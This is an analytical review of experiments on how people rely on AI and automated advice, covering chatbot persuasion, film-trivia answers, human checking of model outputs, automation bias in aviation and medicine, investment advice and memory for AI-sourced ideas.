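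Students learned to follow the always-wrong assistant less and the always-right one more. When the always-wrong assistant disagreed with them, it persuaded them 56% of the time in the first conversation and 35% in the fourth. The always-right assistant's rate rose from 80% to 95%. In the fifth conversation, about a question on which the student had been very unsure, the assistant argued for the answer the student had not chosen. It persuaded 95% of students if it had always been right before and 61% if it had always been wrong. Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance.

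Without feedback, students did not learn to discount the bad assistant. Jones and colleagues report that in this condition an always-wrong assistant persuaded people 48% of the time and an always-right one 38%. People apparently could not tell from the arguments alone which assistant was misleading them. Their reliance therefore seems to be a guess, which they revise when they see results but can't revise otherwise. For hard questions in everyday life, results often come late or never. The instructions in the first experiment referred only to "an advisor", so some participants may not have known that they were adopting an AI's suggestions.

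People's reliance on a chatbot's investment advice is harder to explain as a reasonable bet that the advice is right. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) had people choose between two virtual index funds, one strictly better than the other. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of people choosing it by over 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered that share by almost 30. Telling people that the chatbot came from a bank with an interest in the outcome did not weaken its influence, though anyone weighing up its reliability should have become at least a little more cautious.

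### Film questions and the option to say "I don't know"

Shaw and Nave recorded whether people were right or wrong, but someone who doesn't know can also decline to answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) studied this option in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, which reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. The researchers chose details that people would find hard and that the language model Step 3.5 Flash would almost always get wrong. Participants could query the model directly in the first experiment, and saw its stored answers in the other four.

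The table shows how often people declined to answer, including blank and nonsense responses, and how often they were right. "Stakes" means they gained $0.10 for a right answer, lost $0.10 for a wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know".

| Study | Declined, no AI | Declined, AI | Right, no AI | Right, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2, no stakes | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
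| 2, stakes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3, no stakes | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3, stakes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4, no stakes | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4, stakes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

In Study 4, the AI's answer appeared automatically, and people declined about as rarely as when they had to ask for it.

One of the 18 stored answers was right according to the researchers' list (the turtle is green), and another was partly right. A participant who copied everything would therefore have scored between 6% and 11%. People with AI and no stakes scored between 7% and 11%, so most of them must have copied nearly everything. They also copied wrong answers to many questions they could have answered correctly, since people without AI got over a quarter of the questions right.

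Without stakes, there was no penalty for writing down a wrong answer from the AI, so the only advantage of saying "I don't know" was honesty. With stakes, answering was worthwhile only if the chance of being right was above 50%. In Study 2, stakes reduced requests for advice from 5.44 to 4.93 out of six, and people with AI became more accurate, but they still almost never said "I don't know". In Studies 3 and 4, where every question came with a reminder of the stakes, the share who declined to answer rose by about 6 points but remained far below that of people without AI.

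The fall in requests can't explain most of the gain in accuracy. People in Study 2 asked for help with about 8% fewer of the questions, and answering those alone would have raised their accuracy by about 2 points, but it rose by 7. They must also have rejected more of the advice they saw. Some may have looked up answers elsewhere, which the researchers did not record. If so, stakes should also have made people without AI more accurate, which happened in Study 2 but not in Studies 3 and 4.

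Marcoccia and colleagues also asked participants in Study 2 how confident they were in each answer, which makes it possible to separate a bad decision from a false belief. Without stakes, average confidence was 29.6 out of 100 for people without AI, close to the 28% they got right. It was 75.9 for people with AI, who got 10% right. (People without AI said "I don't know" more often, which probably lowered their average. If they rated all those responses at zero, their confidence in their real answers was still only about 36.)

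When money was at stake, people who could use the AI had an average confidence of 73.5. Someone who believes she has a 73.5% chance of being right should answer rather than decline. Her decision is reasonable given her belief, but the belief is badly wrong, as in the earlier worked example of overtrust on a hard task. Under the payment rule, people with AI lost an average of about 38 cents over the six questions, compared with about 7 cents for people without it.

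Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people's behaviour "cannot be read as sensible delegation to a reliable tool", because the advice was usually wrong, but the participants did not know that. The researchers chose questions that this model would get wrong, and three stronger models often answered all but the hardest question correctly. It may be reasonable in general to believe that an unnamed AI has a three-in-four chance of knowing a fact about a film. The experiments show that people can't tell when such a belief misleads them, but not that they overestimate AI on ordinary questions.

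They also can't show whether difficulty increases reliance, because all six questions were hard. To test that, the researchers would have to add easy questions with equally wrong AI answers. For example, someone who has just watched *Bend It Like Beckham* would presumably reject an AI's claim that the team plays in yellow.

### Checking answers with AI help

Researchers can also study mistakes that a model makes on its own. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* did this with questions on which GPT-5-mini had low confidence. Showing people the model's two most likely answers helped them significantly when the model was right but not when it was wrong.

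The paper also tested a different form of help, in which GPT-5-mini split each question into an average of nine subtasks, passed those it was unsure about to a person, and combined all the answers into a final one. Accuracy no longer depended in the same way on whether the model had been right. The paper attributes this to people not seeing the model's answers, although according to its description of the method, they did see proposed answers to the subtasks.

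In this condition, the model gave people only 20% of subtasks overall and 0.5% of those for questions about long texts, so people's resistance to wrong suggestions can hardly explain the 25-point rise in accuracy on the long-text questions. On a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy fell by 41.7 points. Using subtasks also didn't help detect deception, because the model split conversations by topic (into questions about gardening advice, for example) and created no subtask to check whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously.

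Some of the same researchers then ran a much larger study, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026). They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe or whether a model was lying. Sampura Research led the work, with co-authors from several universities and the UK AI Security Institute. For each question, three people voted on the answer. Some had no help, some saw up to three candidate answers from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, and some worked through subtasks from Google's Gemini. Some figures in the next table are calculated from the shares in the paper.

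| Questions | Right without help | Right with help |
|---|---|---|
| **Candidate answers (Sonnet)** | | |
| Model wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Model right | 76% | 84% |
| All | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| **Subtasks (Gemini)** | | |
| Model wrong | 36.2% | 21.8% |
| Model right | 78% | 89% |
| All | 62.5% | 64.5% |

Overall accuracy barely changed when groups had Sonnet's candidate answers, but they corrected far fewer of its mistakes. Out of 1,000 questions, they would correct Sonnet on about 71, compared with about 127 for unaided groups.

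In the larger study, splitting questions into subtasks did not protect people from the model's mistakes. Gemini had already filled in 96% of the subtasks in the largest set of questions, so people mostly reviewed its answers. The earlier result came from only 122 questions, so the larger study is a good reason to doubt that splitting up a problem is enough protection by itself.

Shi and colleagues don't claim that the help caused the drop, because they didn't design the comparison between groups to test causation. The models they scored could also search the web for some of the factual questions, while the versions that helped people could not, so a person may have seen a different answer from the one the researchers graded.

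The candidate answers appeared in random order with no sign of which one Sonnet preferred, so people could not simply defer to its recommendation. Yet when Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong and another candidate was right, people who chose one of the candidates picked the right one only 11% of the time in a test of lie detection and 16% in a test about emotional conversations. Choosing at random among the three would have given 33%. The preferred wrong answer may have come with the most convincing explanation, or whatever led Sonnet to prefer it may also have made it plausible to people.

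In this study, questions that were hard for people tended to be hard for Sonnet too, unlike the maths problems that Dreyfuss and Raux gave to ChatGPT-3.5. Sonnet was right about 80% of the time when an unaided group was right, but only about 41% of the time when the group was wrong. It could still have corrected many of the groups' mistakes, but anyone who expected it to be as reliable on the questions that groups got wrong as on the others would have trusted it too much. The researchers chose the tasks because models do poorly on them, so Sonnet may do better on everyday questions.

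### Confidence after AI advice

People usually become more confident after using AI, even when it is wrong. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, average confidence was 77.0% among people with the chatbot and 65.3% among those without it, and confidence among those with the chatbot did not fall significantly as they received more wrong answers. In the third experiment, which asked people how confident they were on each puzzle, they were about as confident when the chatbot had the wrong answer as when it had the right one. They were still more likely to be right on puzzles where they felt more confident.

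Some of the extra confidence is justified, because AI advice often makes people more accurate. In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026), people became more confident in 35.9% of cases after reading an AI's analysis and less confident in 5.1%. Their accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5%. In the film experiments, by contrast, confidence more than doubled while accuracy fell by almost two thirds.

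*Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions* (Salvador, 2026) describes an experiment published in the journal *Decision Support Systems*. Leily Soleimanof and Derrick Neufeld had 440 people play a money-sharing game after a short conversation with another player. Participants predicted how much the other player had given them, rated their confidence and then saw an estimate that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers had set this estimate above or below the participant's own prediction. Participants were less confident afterwards, especially those who rejected the advice.

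One explanation is that people in the game had already committed to an answer, so the advice always contradicted them. Someone who sticks to her prediction after an AI disagrees has a new reason to doubt it. In the puzzle and film experiments, people could ask the AI before forming an opinion, and many then reported confidence in an answer that came from it.

But disagreement alone doesn't always reduce confidence. In the last conversation of Jones and colleagues' first experiment, the assistant always disagreed with the student, yet average confidence rose from 21% to 76%, while accuracy fell from 51% to 47%. These students started out very unsure and heard a full argument, which most of them accepted, whereas players in the money-sharing game saw only a number, about something no argument could settle. Part of the rise may also be a statistical artefact, because the researchers picked questions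 on which each student's first confidence rating was unusually low. The money-sharing game also had no group without advice, so its players might have become less confident simply because they were asked to think again.

People's confidence before they see the advice also matters, and it is these experiments' closest measure of difficulty. Jones and colleagues found that the assistant persuaded students more easily when they were less sure of their first answer, and estimated that the odds of persuasion were about 2.3 times as high at 20% confidence as at 90%. In the money-sharing game, among people whose confidence was a good guide to their accuracy, 48% of those with low confidence moved towards the advice, compared with 14% of those with high confidence. Confidence made less difference among people for whom it was a poor guide to accuracy.

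## Automation bias in medicine and other supervised work

Pilots, plant operators and doctors followed wrong advice from machines long before chatbots existed, and research on their mistakes led to the idea of automation bias. That research includes the prescribing experiment that Ashkinaze and colleagues cite to support their suggestion that people turn to AI ideas when a task is difficult.

### From cockpits to clinics

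In a 1992 flight simulator study, Mosier and colleagues simulated an engine fire in which an automated checklist recommended shutting down the wrong engine. The cockpit instruments contradicted this advice, but 75% of the pilots followed it. With a traditional checklist, 25% made the same mistake. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), who recount the study in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, also describe how operators of the US Army's Patriot missile system fired on a British and an American aircraft during the 2003 Iraq War, killing three people. The operators had accepted the system's classification of the aircraft as threats, although they had noticed that some of its displays were wrong.

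Researchers found similar errors in process control, where operators supervise industrial plants, and later in medicine. *Black Box Warning* (2023), an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of computer readings of heart traces. Clinicians in the study accepted a quarter of the computer's wrong diagnoses of atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder. The article predicts that language models will lead doctors to make the same kinds of error.

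Mosier and Skitka explained automation bias as a way of saving mental effort rather than a belief that machines know better. Others, including the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, attribute it to overtrust. The two explanations may apply to different situations. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, Skitka found that when contrary information was easy to see, belief in the superiority of computers strongly predicted who followed wrong advice. When the information was harder to obtain, Skitka argued, attention and effort mattered much more.

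### Not looking, or looking and deferring

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish two kinds of automation bias. Weak automation bias means relying on a machine's cue, or on the absence of one, without looking at available contrary evidence. Strong automation bias means relying on the machine even after looking at that evidence. For example, a pilot may drift off altitude because the autopilot gave no warning. The bias is weak if the pilot never looked at the altimeter, and strong if the pilot read it and still trusted the autopilot.

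Strong automation bias involves a decision to defer to the machine, while weak automation bias can be an unnoticed slip. When the machine gives no alert, there is no suggestion to adopt. But not checking can also be a choice, for example if a doctor decides that a system is reliable enough not to need it. So the fact that someone didn't check doesn't show that they relied on the machine by accident.

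The definition also requires that the person could practically have obtained the contrary evidence. If a heavy workload or poor design made checking unreasonably difficult, Jovchevski and colleagues do not count the error as automation bias. As tasks get harder to check, people may therefore accept more wrong advice while fewer of their errors count as bias.

Jovchevski and colleagues argue that trust in a system is excessive when it goes beyond what the system can do, however unsure the person feels. They are responding to the objection that strong automation bias may just be sensible deference by people who doubt their own judgment. In their example, a loan officer thinks an applicant with an irregular income is probably creditworthy, but isn't confident. An AI rates the applicant as high-risk. The officer knows that the AI's training data included too few people with such incomes, but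 defers to it because it has usually been right. The example is convincing, but only because the officer knew about the AI's weakness beforehand.

Jovchevski and colleagues cite an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues (2024) as evidence that strong automation bias exists. Participants studied another player's record and judged whether that player would cooperate with them. Among those who thought cooperation very unlikely, 6% of people without advice chose to cooperate, compared with 44% of those whom a supposed AI advised to cooperate. The same kind of advice from a supposed human expert had no significant effect. The participants who followed the AI's advice had formed a view and then acted against it, so inattention can't easily explain the result. Whether they trusted the AI too much depends on how well they could have expected it to predict the other player.

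### Prescribing with wrong alerts

Lyell and colleagues' 2017 prescribing experiment, introduced in the first section, gave each of the 120 medical students nine scenarios, each with one dangerous drug. The software gave correct alerts in three scenarios and no alerts in another three. In each of the remaining three, it missed the dangerous drug and gave a false alarm for a safe one. Simple scenarios listed three drugs and complex ones listed eight.

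The students had a good opportunity to catch these mistakes. They had no time limit, and the software included a reliable drug reference. The researchers told them that the alerts were highly accurate but had occasionally been wrong, so they should always double-check.

| Error | No alerts | Correct alerts | Incorrect alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the dangerous drug, simple | 45.8% | 7.5% | 79.2% |
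| Missed the dangerous drug, complex | 48.3% | 9.2% | 75.0% |
| Left out a safe drug, simple | 3.3% | 4.2% | 69.2% |
| Left out a safe drug, complex | 12.5% | 10.0% | 64.2% |

Incorrect alerts clearly did harm, but many students would have missed the dangerous drug anyway. In simple scenarios, the incorrect alerts account for about 33 of the 79 misses per 100 students. They misled about 61% of the students who would have caught the danger without alerts, compared with about 52% in complex scenarios.

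The missing alert may not be the only cause of these extra misses. Every scenario contained exactly one dangerous drug, so students may have noticed this and stopped searching after removing the drug with the false alarm. Separating the two effects would have required scenarios with a missing alert but no false alarm.

The students also overrode correct alerts in 8.3% of scenarios, and some explained that the dangerous prescription was the patient's usual dose. They had trouble recognising both when the software was right and when it was wrong.

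Complexity had no significant effect on either kind of error when the alerts were incorrect. This is a weak test of difficulty, because the complex scenarios were barely harder without alerts (see the first section). The result is also imprecise. With incorrect alerts, students missed the dangerous drug 4.2 points less often in complex scenarios, but the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 15 points to a rise of about 7.

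In three of the nine scenarios, the task was simple but students were interrupted and had to calculate a dose before they could continue. The interruptions had no significant effect either. Lyell and colleagues suggest that the half-finished orders on the screen helped students pick up where they had left off.

They contrast their result with an experiment by Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in which people supervised an automated system and had to notice when it failed. In the easier version, the gauges had danger zones marked on them. In the harder version, people saw only numbers and had to remember the critical values for four types of reading, and they did worse. But having to remember the values makes both the task itself and checking the automation harder, so this result alone doesn't show that people relied more on the machine.

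### What the students checked

The software recorded which pages of the drug reference the students opened. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019) analysed these records in *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, excluding the scenarios with interruptions. The table combines simple and complex scenarios.

| Drug and alert | Opened its reference page | Error rate if opened | Error rate if not opened |
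|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous drug, alerts switched off | 47.1% | 35.4% | 57.5% |
| Dangerous drug, correct alert | 44.2% | 7.5% | 9.0% |
| Dangerous drug, alert missing | 15.4% | 45.9% | 82.8% |
| Safe drug, false alarm | 48.9% | 45.9% | 82.8% |

(The identical error rates in the last two rows are a coincidence.)

With the alerts off, students looked up the dangerous drug about as often as they looked up a flagged drug with the alerts on. But when the software was on and failed to flag the dangerous drug, only 15.4% looked it up. The alerts therefore seem to have directed students' checking to the flagged drugs and away from the others. *When Silence Signals Safety*, a 2026 editorial on AI systems that screen prescriptions, likewise warns that if a system holds back alerts it rates as low-risk, staff may take the absence of an alert as confirmation that a prescription is correct.

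Students who didn't open the relevant page made more errors, and Lyell and colleagues think it very likely that reduced checking caused them. But reduced checking probably explains only part of the increase in errors. The share of students who missed the dangerous drug was 47% with the alerts off and 77% when the alert was missing. If students had only opened the page less often, and error rates among those who did and didn't open it had stayed the same, the share would have risen to about 54%. Most of the increase came from students who made more errors than those who, by this measure, checked just as much with the alerts off. Students who opened no page may also have thought less about whether the drug was safe.

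Jovchevski and colleagues use this prescribing experiment as an example of weak automation bias. That description fits the missed dangers fairly well, since only 17 of the students' 185 misses with incorrect alerts came after they had opened the page that described the danger. It fits the false alarms less well, because in 51 of the 147 cases where students wrongly left out a safe drug, they had opened the page that contradicted the alert.

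Those 51 cases are not necessarily strong automation bias. A student may have understood the page but trusted the alert more, or may have skimmed the page and missed the point, which would be the "looking but not seeing" effect mentioned earlier. Students who avoided errors spent more of their time reading the reference, so some of the others may have read too little. Researchers could tell the two apart by asking students to summarize the page before making their final decision.

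### Does overload cause automation bias?

In a separate analysis of the same experiment, Lyell and colleagues (2019) measured the students' cognitive load, the mental effort the task took. Students who missed dangerous drugs had a significantly lower load than those who did not. If they had missed the drugs because they were overwhelmed, their load should have been higher. For false alarms, load did not differ between students who made the error and those who avoided it.

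This is evidence against a simple version of the overload explanation. But people who check less will feel less load, so the low load may be a result of relying on the alerts. They may also have checked less because they expected proper checking to be tiring, which is another version of the overload explanation.

The records of checking are consistent with this second possibility. Students who used the reference spent 33.6% of their time reading it in simple scenarios and 19.5% in complex ones. Complex scenarios took about twice as long (a median of 5 minutes 25 seconds, against 2 minutes 45 seconds), so the total reading time was roughly a minute in both. That averages about 18 seconds per drug in a simple scenario and 8 seconds in a complex one. These figures are rough because the median times also include students who never opened the reference, but they suggest that students did not increase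 their checking in proportion to the number of drugs.

Participants also found complex scenarios more demanding. Lyell and colleagues are puzzled that complexity reduced the share of time spent checking without increasing automation bias. They suggest that both kinds of scenario may already have been complex enough to cause the bias. The experiment can't test this explanation because it had no very easy scenarios to check, such as one with a single drug and a one-line reference entry.

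### Family doctors and hard cases

Ashkinaze and colleagues cite a prescribing study by Goddard and colleagues (2014) when discussing task difficulty. Goddard's doctoral thesis, *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (2012), describes the research in detail. Twenty-six British family doctors each decided what to prescribe in 20 scenarios, saw advice from a simulated computer system and could then change their decision. The advice was right 70% of the time.

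The doctors changed their answer in 22.5% of cases after seeing the advice, and their accuracy rose from 50.4% to 58.3%. In 27 of the 520 cases (5.2%), they abandoned a right answer for a wrong one. This error was possible only when their first answer was right and the advice was wrong. If their first answers were right equally often whether the advice was right or wrong, there were about 79 such cases, and the doctors made the error in 34% of them. Under the same assumption, they corrected about 38% of their wrong answers when the advice was right. The similar rates suggest that they could hardly tell good advice from bad.

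Goddard compared medium-difficulty scenarios with hard ones. The p-values in the table are two-sided and calculated from the test statistics in the thesis.

| Measure | Result in hard cases | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Right first answers | Fewer | 0.0002 |
| Confidence before advice | Lower | below 0.0001 |
| Changed answers | More | 0.12 |
| Right answers changed to wrong ones | No clear difference | 0.52 |

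The hard cases really were harder, so this is a better test of difficulty than the experiment with medical students. But the increase in changed answers was not significant, and the p-value of 0.06 given in the thesis is one-sided. The discussion in the thesis still states that difficulty affected how often doctors changed their answers.

Even a significant increase would not have shown that doctors were more willing to follow advice on hard cases, because doctors who are wrong more often have more reason to change their answers. Suppose doctors are right on 60% of medium cases and 40% of hard ones, and the advice is right on 70% of each. Either the doctor or the advice, but not both, will be right in 46 of 100 medium cases and 54 of 100 hard ones. A doctor who follows the advice in 40% of these cases will change about 18 answers on medium cases and 22 on hard ones, despite being equally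 willing to follow it on both.

The last row of Goddard's table is also hard to interpret. In the same example, wrong advice would contradict a right answer in 18 of 100 medium cases and 12 of 100 hard ones. If doctors made equally many harmful changes in both groups, they would be following wrong advice that contradicted a right answer 1.5 times as often in the hard cases. With only 27 harmful changes in total, the study was too small to detect such a difference reliably.

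Goddard's findings on confidence are clearer. On a six-point scale, doctors' average confidence in their first answer was 3.76 when they later changed it and 4.5 when they kept it. They were also less confident on hard cases, so difficulty could affect reliance by making them doubt their answers. But people can reasonably change an answer they doubt, so this finding is not evidence of overreliance.

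Doctors who said they trusted the simulated system changed their answers more often than those who distrusted it, while trust in such systems in general made no difference. However, the doctors rated the simulated system after using it, so their ratings may partly reflect what they had done. Four doctors called the advice unreliable, but all four had changed some answers after seeing it, and two had made harmful changes.

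Doctors with more years of experience changed their answers less often (a correlation of −0.61), although their first answers were not significantly more accurate. The security professionals in the forecasting experiment also discounted advice without being much better at the task. It is uncertain how far Goddard's results apply to other family doctors, since a mailing to 3,005 of them brought only 23 to the study's website.

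Goddard's study therefore gives only weak support to the idea that difficulty increases reliance, and none to the idea that it increases harmful reliance. Ashkinaze and colleagues call the link a "theoretical account", which is more accurate than calling it an established finding. The doctors also received advice after making their decisions, which is quite different from reading AI ideas before thinking of one's own.

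### When checking is the hard part

*Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017) reviews 40 studies, six of them from health care, to examine whether automation bias depends on how hard it is to check the machine. Lyell and Coiera rated how complex it was to check the automation in each task. They found that the bias occurs even when people are doing a single task, although many researchers who study people's work with machines had believed it occurs only when people are doing several at once. The single tasks in which it occurred typically involved diagnosis rather than monitoring and had automation that was complex to check.

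This could explain why a doctor with one heart trace and no distractions still accepts a computer's wrong reading. To check it, the doctor has to interpret the trace independently, which is the work the computer was supposed to save. A pilot monitoring an autopilot may only need to compare two altitudes, but can forget to while busy with something else.

The review is weaker evidence than an experiment that changes only the effort of checking. Diagnosis and monitoring differ in many other ways, and few of the 40 studies reported whether errors were significantly more common with automation than without it. In the prescribing experiment, complex scenarios should have been much harder to check. Finding the dangerous drug by looking drugs up in random order takes an average of 2 look-ups among three drugs and 4.5 among eight. Yet when the alerts were incorrect, the students did not make significantly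 more errors on the complex scenarios. These studies therefore don't establish that the effort of checking matters more than difficulty, though the argument is plausible.

In their review, Lyell and Coiera conclude that automation bias seems to go with high cognitive load. The later finding that students who missed errors had a low load is compatible with this, because they rated how demanding it would be to check the machine properly, while the students' load reflected the effort they actually made. People may make little effort because checking properly would take so much.

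### Easy and hard cancers

Mammogram research allows a more direct comparison of easy and hard cases. *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013) reanalysed a study in which 50 professionals examined 180 mammograms with and without software that marked suspicious areas. Sixty of the mammograms showed cancer. The original study had found no significant average effect of the software.

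Povyakalo and colleagues measured a cancer's difficulty by the share of professionals who missed it without the software. They measured each professional's skill as

skill = share of cancers correctly recalled − share of healthy cases wrongly recalled

both without the software. "Recalled" means that the professional would have called the patient back for more tests.

On the 45 easier cancers, the software raised the detection rate of the 44 less skilled professionals by 1.6 percentage points, or about 32 more detections in 1,980 readings. On the 15 harder cancers, it lowered the detection rate of the six most skilled by 14.5 points, or about 13 fewer detections in 90 readings. Averaging across all professionals and cancers can easily obscure these opposite effects.

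One explanation is that skilled professionals took the absence of a mark as a sign that there was no cancer. The software had marked most of the easier cancers correctly, but in earlier work on the same data, the researchers found that it had missed most of the harder ones. If they did take it that way, overreliance did more harm on hard cases because the software was worse at them and skilled professionals had more correct judgments to lose, not necessarily because they relied on it more.

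The result for skilled professionals is uncertain. Povyakalo and colleagues chose the dividing lines between groups after examining the data, and one group contained only six people. People who score highest in one test also tend to score lower in the next, even if nothing has changed. The researchers think this probably had little effect on the results, because their measure of skill was not significantly related to how many cancers people detected without the software. But the p-value for that relationship was 0.08, so this is only limited evidence against such an effect.

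In a later experiment, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) found that wrong advice reduced accuracy more among less experienced radiologists. According to Inside Precision Medicine, these radiologists gave a mammogram the correct score on a standard scale almost 80% of the time when a supposed AI suggested that score, but less than 20% of the time when it suggested a wrong one. Among radiologists with more than 15 years of experience on average, accuracy fell from 82% with correct suggestions to 45.5% with wrong ones.

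If mammograms are harder for less experienced radiologists to read, these figures fit the idea that people follow machines more when a task is hard for them. But the figures compare accuracy with right advice to accuracy with wrong advice, rather than to accuracy alone, so the gap combines the benefit of right advice and the harm of wrong advice. If inexperienced radiologists would have been right 50% of the time alone, wrong advice lowered their accuracy by about 30 points, not 60.

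### Pathologists under time pressure

In a 2025 experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, with and without AI advice. In 67 of the 560 estimates made with AI, they adopted advice that contradicted their own unaided assessment. This improved their accuracy in 29 cases and reduced it in 38. Jovchevski and colleagues present the experiment as a case of strong automation bias.

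The 38 harmful changes are about 7% of all estimates made with AI. As in Goddard's study, this percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how often wrong advice contradicted a better estimate. The difference between 38 and 29 could also easily be due to chance. Experts who changed their minds may have been unable to tell whether the AI was right. But the experiment didn't measure their confidence, so it can't show whether they deferred because they were unsure or despite being fairly sure.

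The experts made some of their estimates under time pressure, which makes both the task and checking the advice harder. Time pressure did not increase how often they made harmful changes, but when they followed wrong advice under time pressure, their estimates moved closer to the AI's and their accuracy suffered more. Counting only harmful changes would therefore miss this increase in reliance. Lyell and Goddard both counted errors or changed answers, so their methods could not have detected an effect on how far estimates moved.

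## Whether people know how much they rely on AI

In Goddard's study, four family doctors changed some answers after seeing advice they called unreliable. They may have followed the advice despite their doubts, or not noticed how much it influenced them. Experiments with investment advice found a similar mismatch between attitude and behaviour in many more people.

### Preferring a human adviser but following the AI

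Antipov (2026), in *Ненавидите нейросети?* ("Do you hate neural networks?"), reports on three experiments by the psychologists Constanza Musso and Andreas Kappes of City St George's, University of London. More than 1,250 people took part. Most first said they would rather get financial advice from a human than from an AI. Participants then made investment decisions with real money at stake. They chose an amount, saw a recommendation from a randomly assigned human or AI adviser, and could then change the amount. In all three experiments, the AI's advice changed people's decisions about as much as the human's did.

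In one of the experiments, people who trusted AI less were more likely to choose a human adviser, but the AI's recommendations did not influence them any less.

*AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making* (Musso, 2023), an earlier poster by the same researchers, indicates the size of these effects. It describes two experiments with 138 and 578 people, which may be two of the three. People in the first experiment slightly preferred human advisers, averaging 56.78 on a scale from 0 (strongly prefer an AI) to 100 (strongly prefer a human). The average weight of advice was 0.43, with no difference between AI and human advisers.

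Preferences did matter a little, in that people who strongly preferred one kind of adviser gave that adviser's recommendations more weight. Musso (2024) reports the same result for the two experiments together in a conference abstract also titled *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making*.

These results don't prove that people were unaware of the AI's influence. People compare two advisers when they state a preference, but they weigh a recommendation by how good it seems. A patient can prefer her doctor to her pharmacist and still do what the pharmacist suggests. In the second experiment on the poster, people's intentions to take advice from a source predicted their behaviour better than their preferences did, so they seem to have had some insight into what they would do. An experimenter could test that insight directly by asking people after each decision how much the recommendation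 had influenced them, then comparing their answers with their actual weight of advice.

People can also understandably fail to predict how much they will rely on AI if they have not seen its advice. *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (2025) reports three experiments with 1,176 people. Participants followed investment recommendations from ChatGPT more often than those from a financial professional, and were more satisfied with them. But when participants could choose their adviser, most picked the professional. The paper concludes that people do not anticipate how much they will appreciate the AI's advice. However, they had to choose before seeing any recommendations, when they may have known little about what ChatGPT could do. Reading its recommendations gave them new information.

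Other research has found that people do act on a preference for human advice. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment in which customers of a European savings bank were more likely to follow advice from a human banker working with an AI than advice from the AI alone, especially for riskier investments. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarises a meta-analysis that found a strong preference for human advice among people who had to decide whether to follow it. It is therefore too early to treat equal influence as a general rule. Bank customers deciding about their own savings may be more cautious than participants in an investment game.

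Musso and Kappes's results distinguish trust from reliance, but they can't show whether anyone relied too much on the AI, because the study did not test whether the AI's recommendations were accurate or profitable.

### Knowing the source without noticing the influence

Participants in these experiments had every reason to notice who was advising them, but in other settings people may miss that information even when it is shown to them. *Marking an informational text as AI-generated does not influence its ratings* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an online experiment in Germany in which readers rated a short nutrition text about the same whether or not a label said that AI had written it. But only about 42% of those who saw the labelled text reported that it mentioned a source. If a label affects only the people who notice it, a 5-point difference among them would become an average difference of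 about 2 points across everyone shown the label. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that readers don't care whether a text comes from AI.

An AI can even persuade people more when they believe it is an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some thought they were talking to a chatbot and others to another participant, but a language model wrote all the replies, with instructions to argue against the person's initial view. People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were persuaded more.

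In pilot studies, people rated AI as harder to persuade than humans, and many described its position as fixed or hard-coded. Tomaino proposes that they saw little point in arguing with it, and became more open to its view because they were not defending their own. People in this situation know they are talking to an AI, but they may not think they are relying on it, since they never asked for advice.

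This result is compatible with the investment experiments, in which AI and human advice had equal influence. Investors could accept or ignore a recommendation, but had nobody to argue with. A reluctance to argue with machines could affect people in a conversation without affecting how they respond to a suggested amount.

### Misremembering whose idea it was

People who knowingly use an AI's idea may not remember a week later that it came from the AI. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) gave 184 people eight problems, such as plastic waste in the oceans, and asked them to write down five ideas for solving each one, using a few keywords per idea. For half the problems, participants worked alone, and for the other half they had to copy their ideas from a chatbot based on GPT-4.1 mini. They then expanded each idea into a sentence, working alone on half of the ideas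 and with the chatbot on the other half.

About a week later, participants saw their 40 sentences mixed with 20 they had never worked on. For each sentence they recognised, they said whether the idea had come from themselves or from working with the AI, and then answered the same question about the wording. The table gives the researchers' estimates for the question about the idea.

| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Named the idea's source correctly | Average confidence (0–100) |
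|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92.4% | 85.2 |
| Chatbot | Participant | 37.7% | 80.0 |
| Participant | Chatbot | 64.0% | 80.3 |
| Chatbot | Chatbot | 79.3% | 78.9 |

When participants had put a chatbot's idea into their own words, they claimed the idea as their own 62% of the time, so their answers were less accurate than random guessing. They also made the opposite mistake, attributing 36% of their own ideas to the chatbot when it had helped write the sentence.

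People seem to have judged where an idea came from partly by who had worded it. Who wrote the sentence changed how often they credited the chatbot with the idea by 28 to 42 percentage points, about as much as who actually came up with the idea (30 to 43 points). This was reasonable, because the test showed only the sentences, not the original keywords, and 58% of participants said that writing style could help them decide. A statistical model of the answers suggests that people remembered the source of only 39% of the ideas they recognised and guessed the rest, compared with 62% remembered for the wording.

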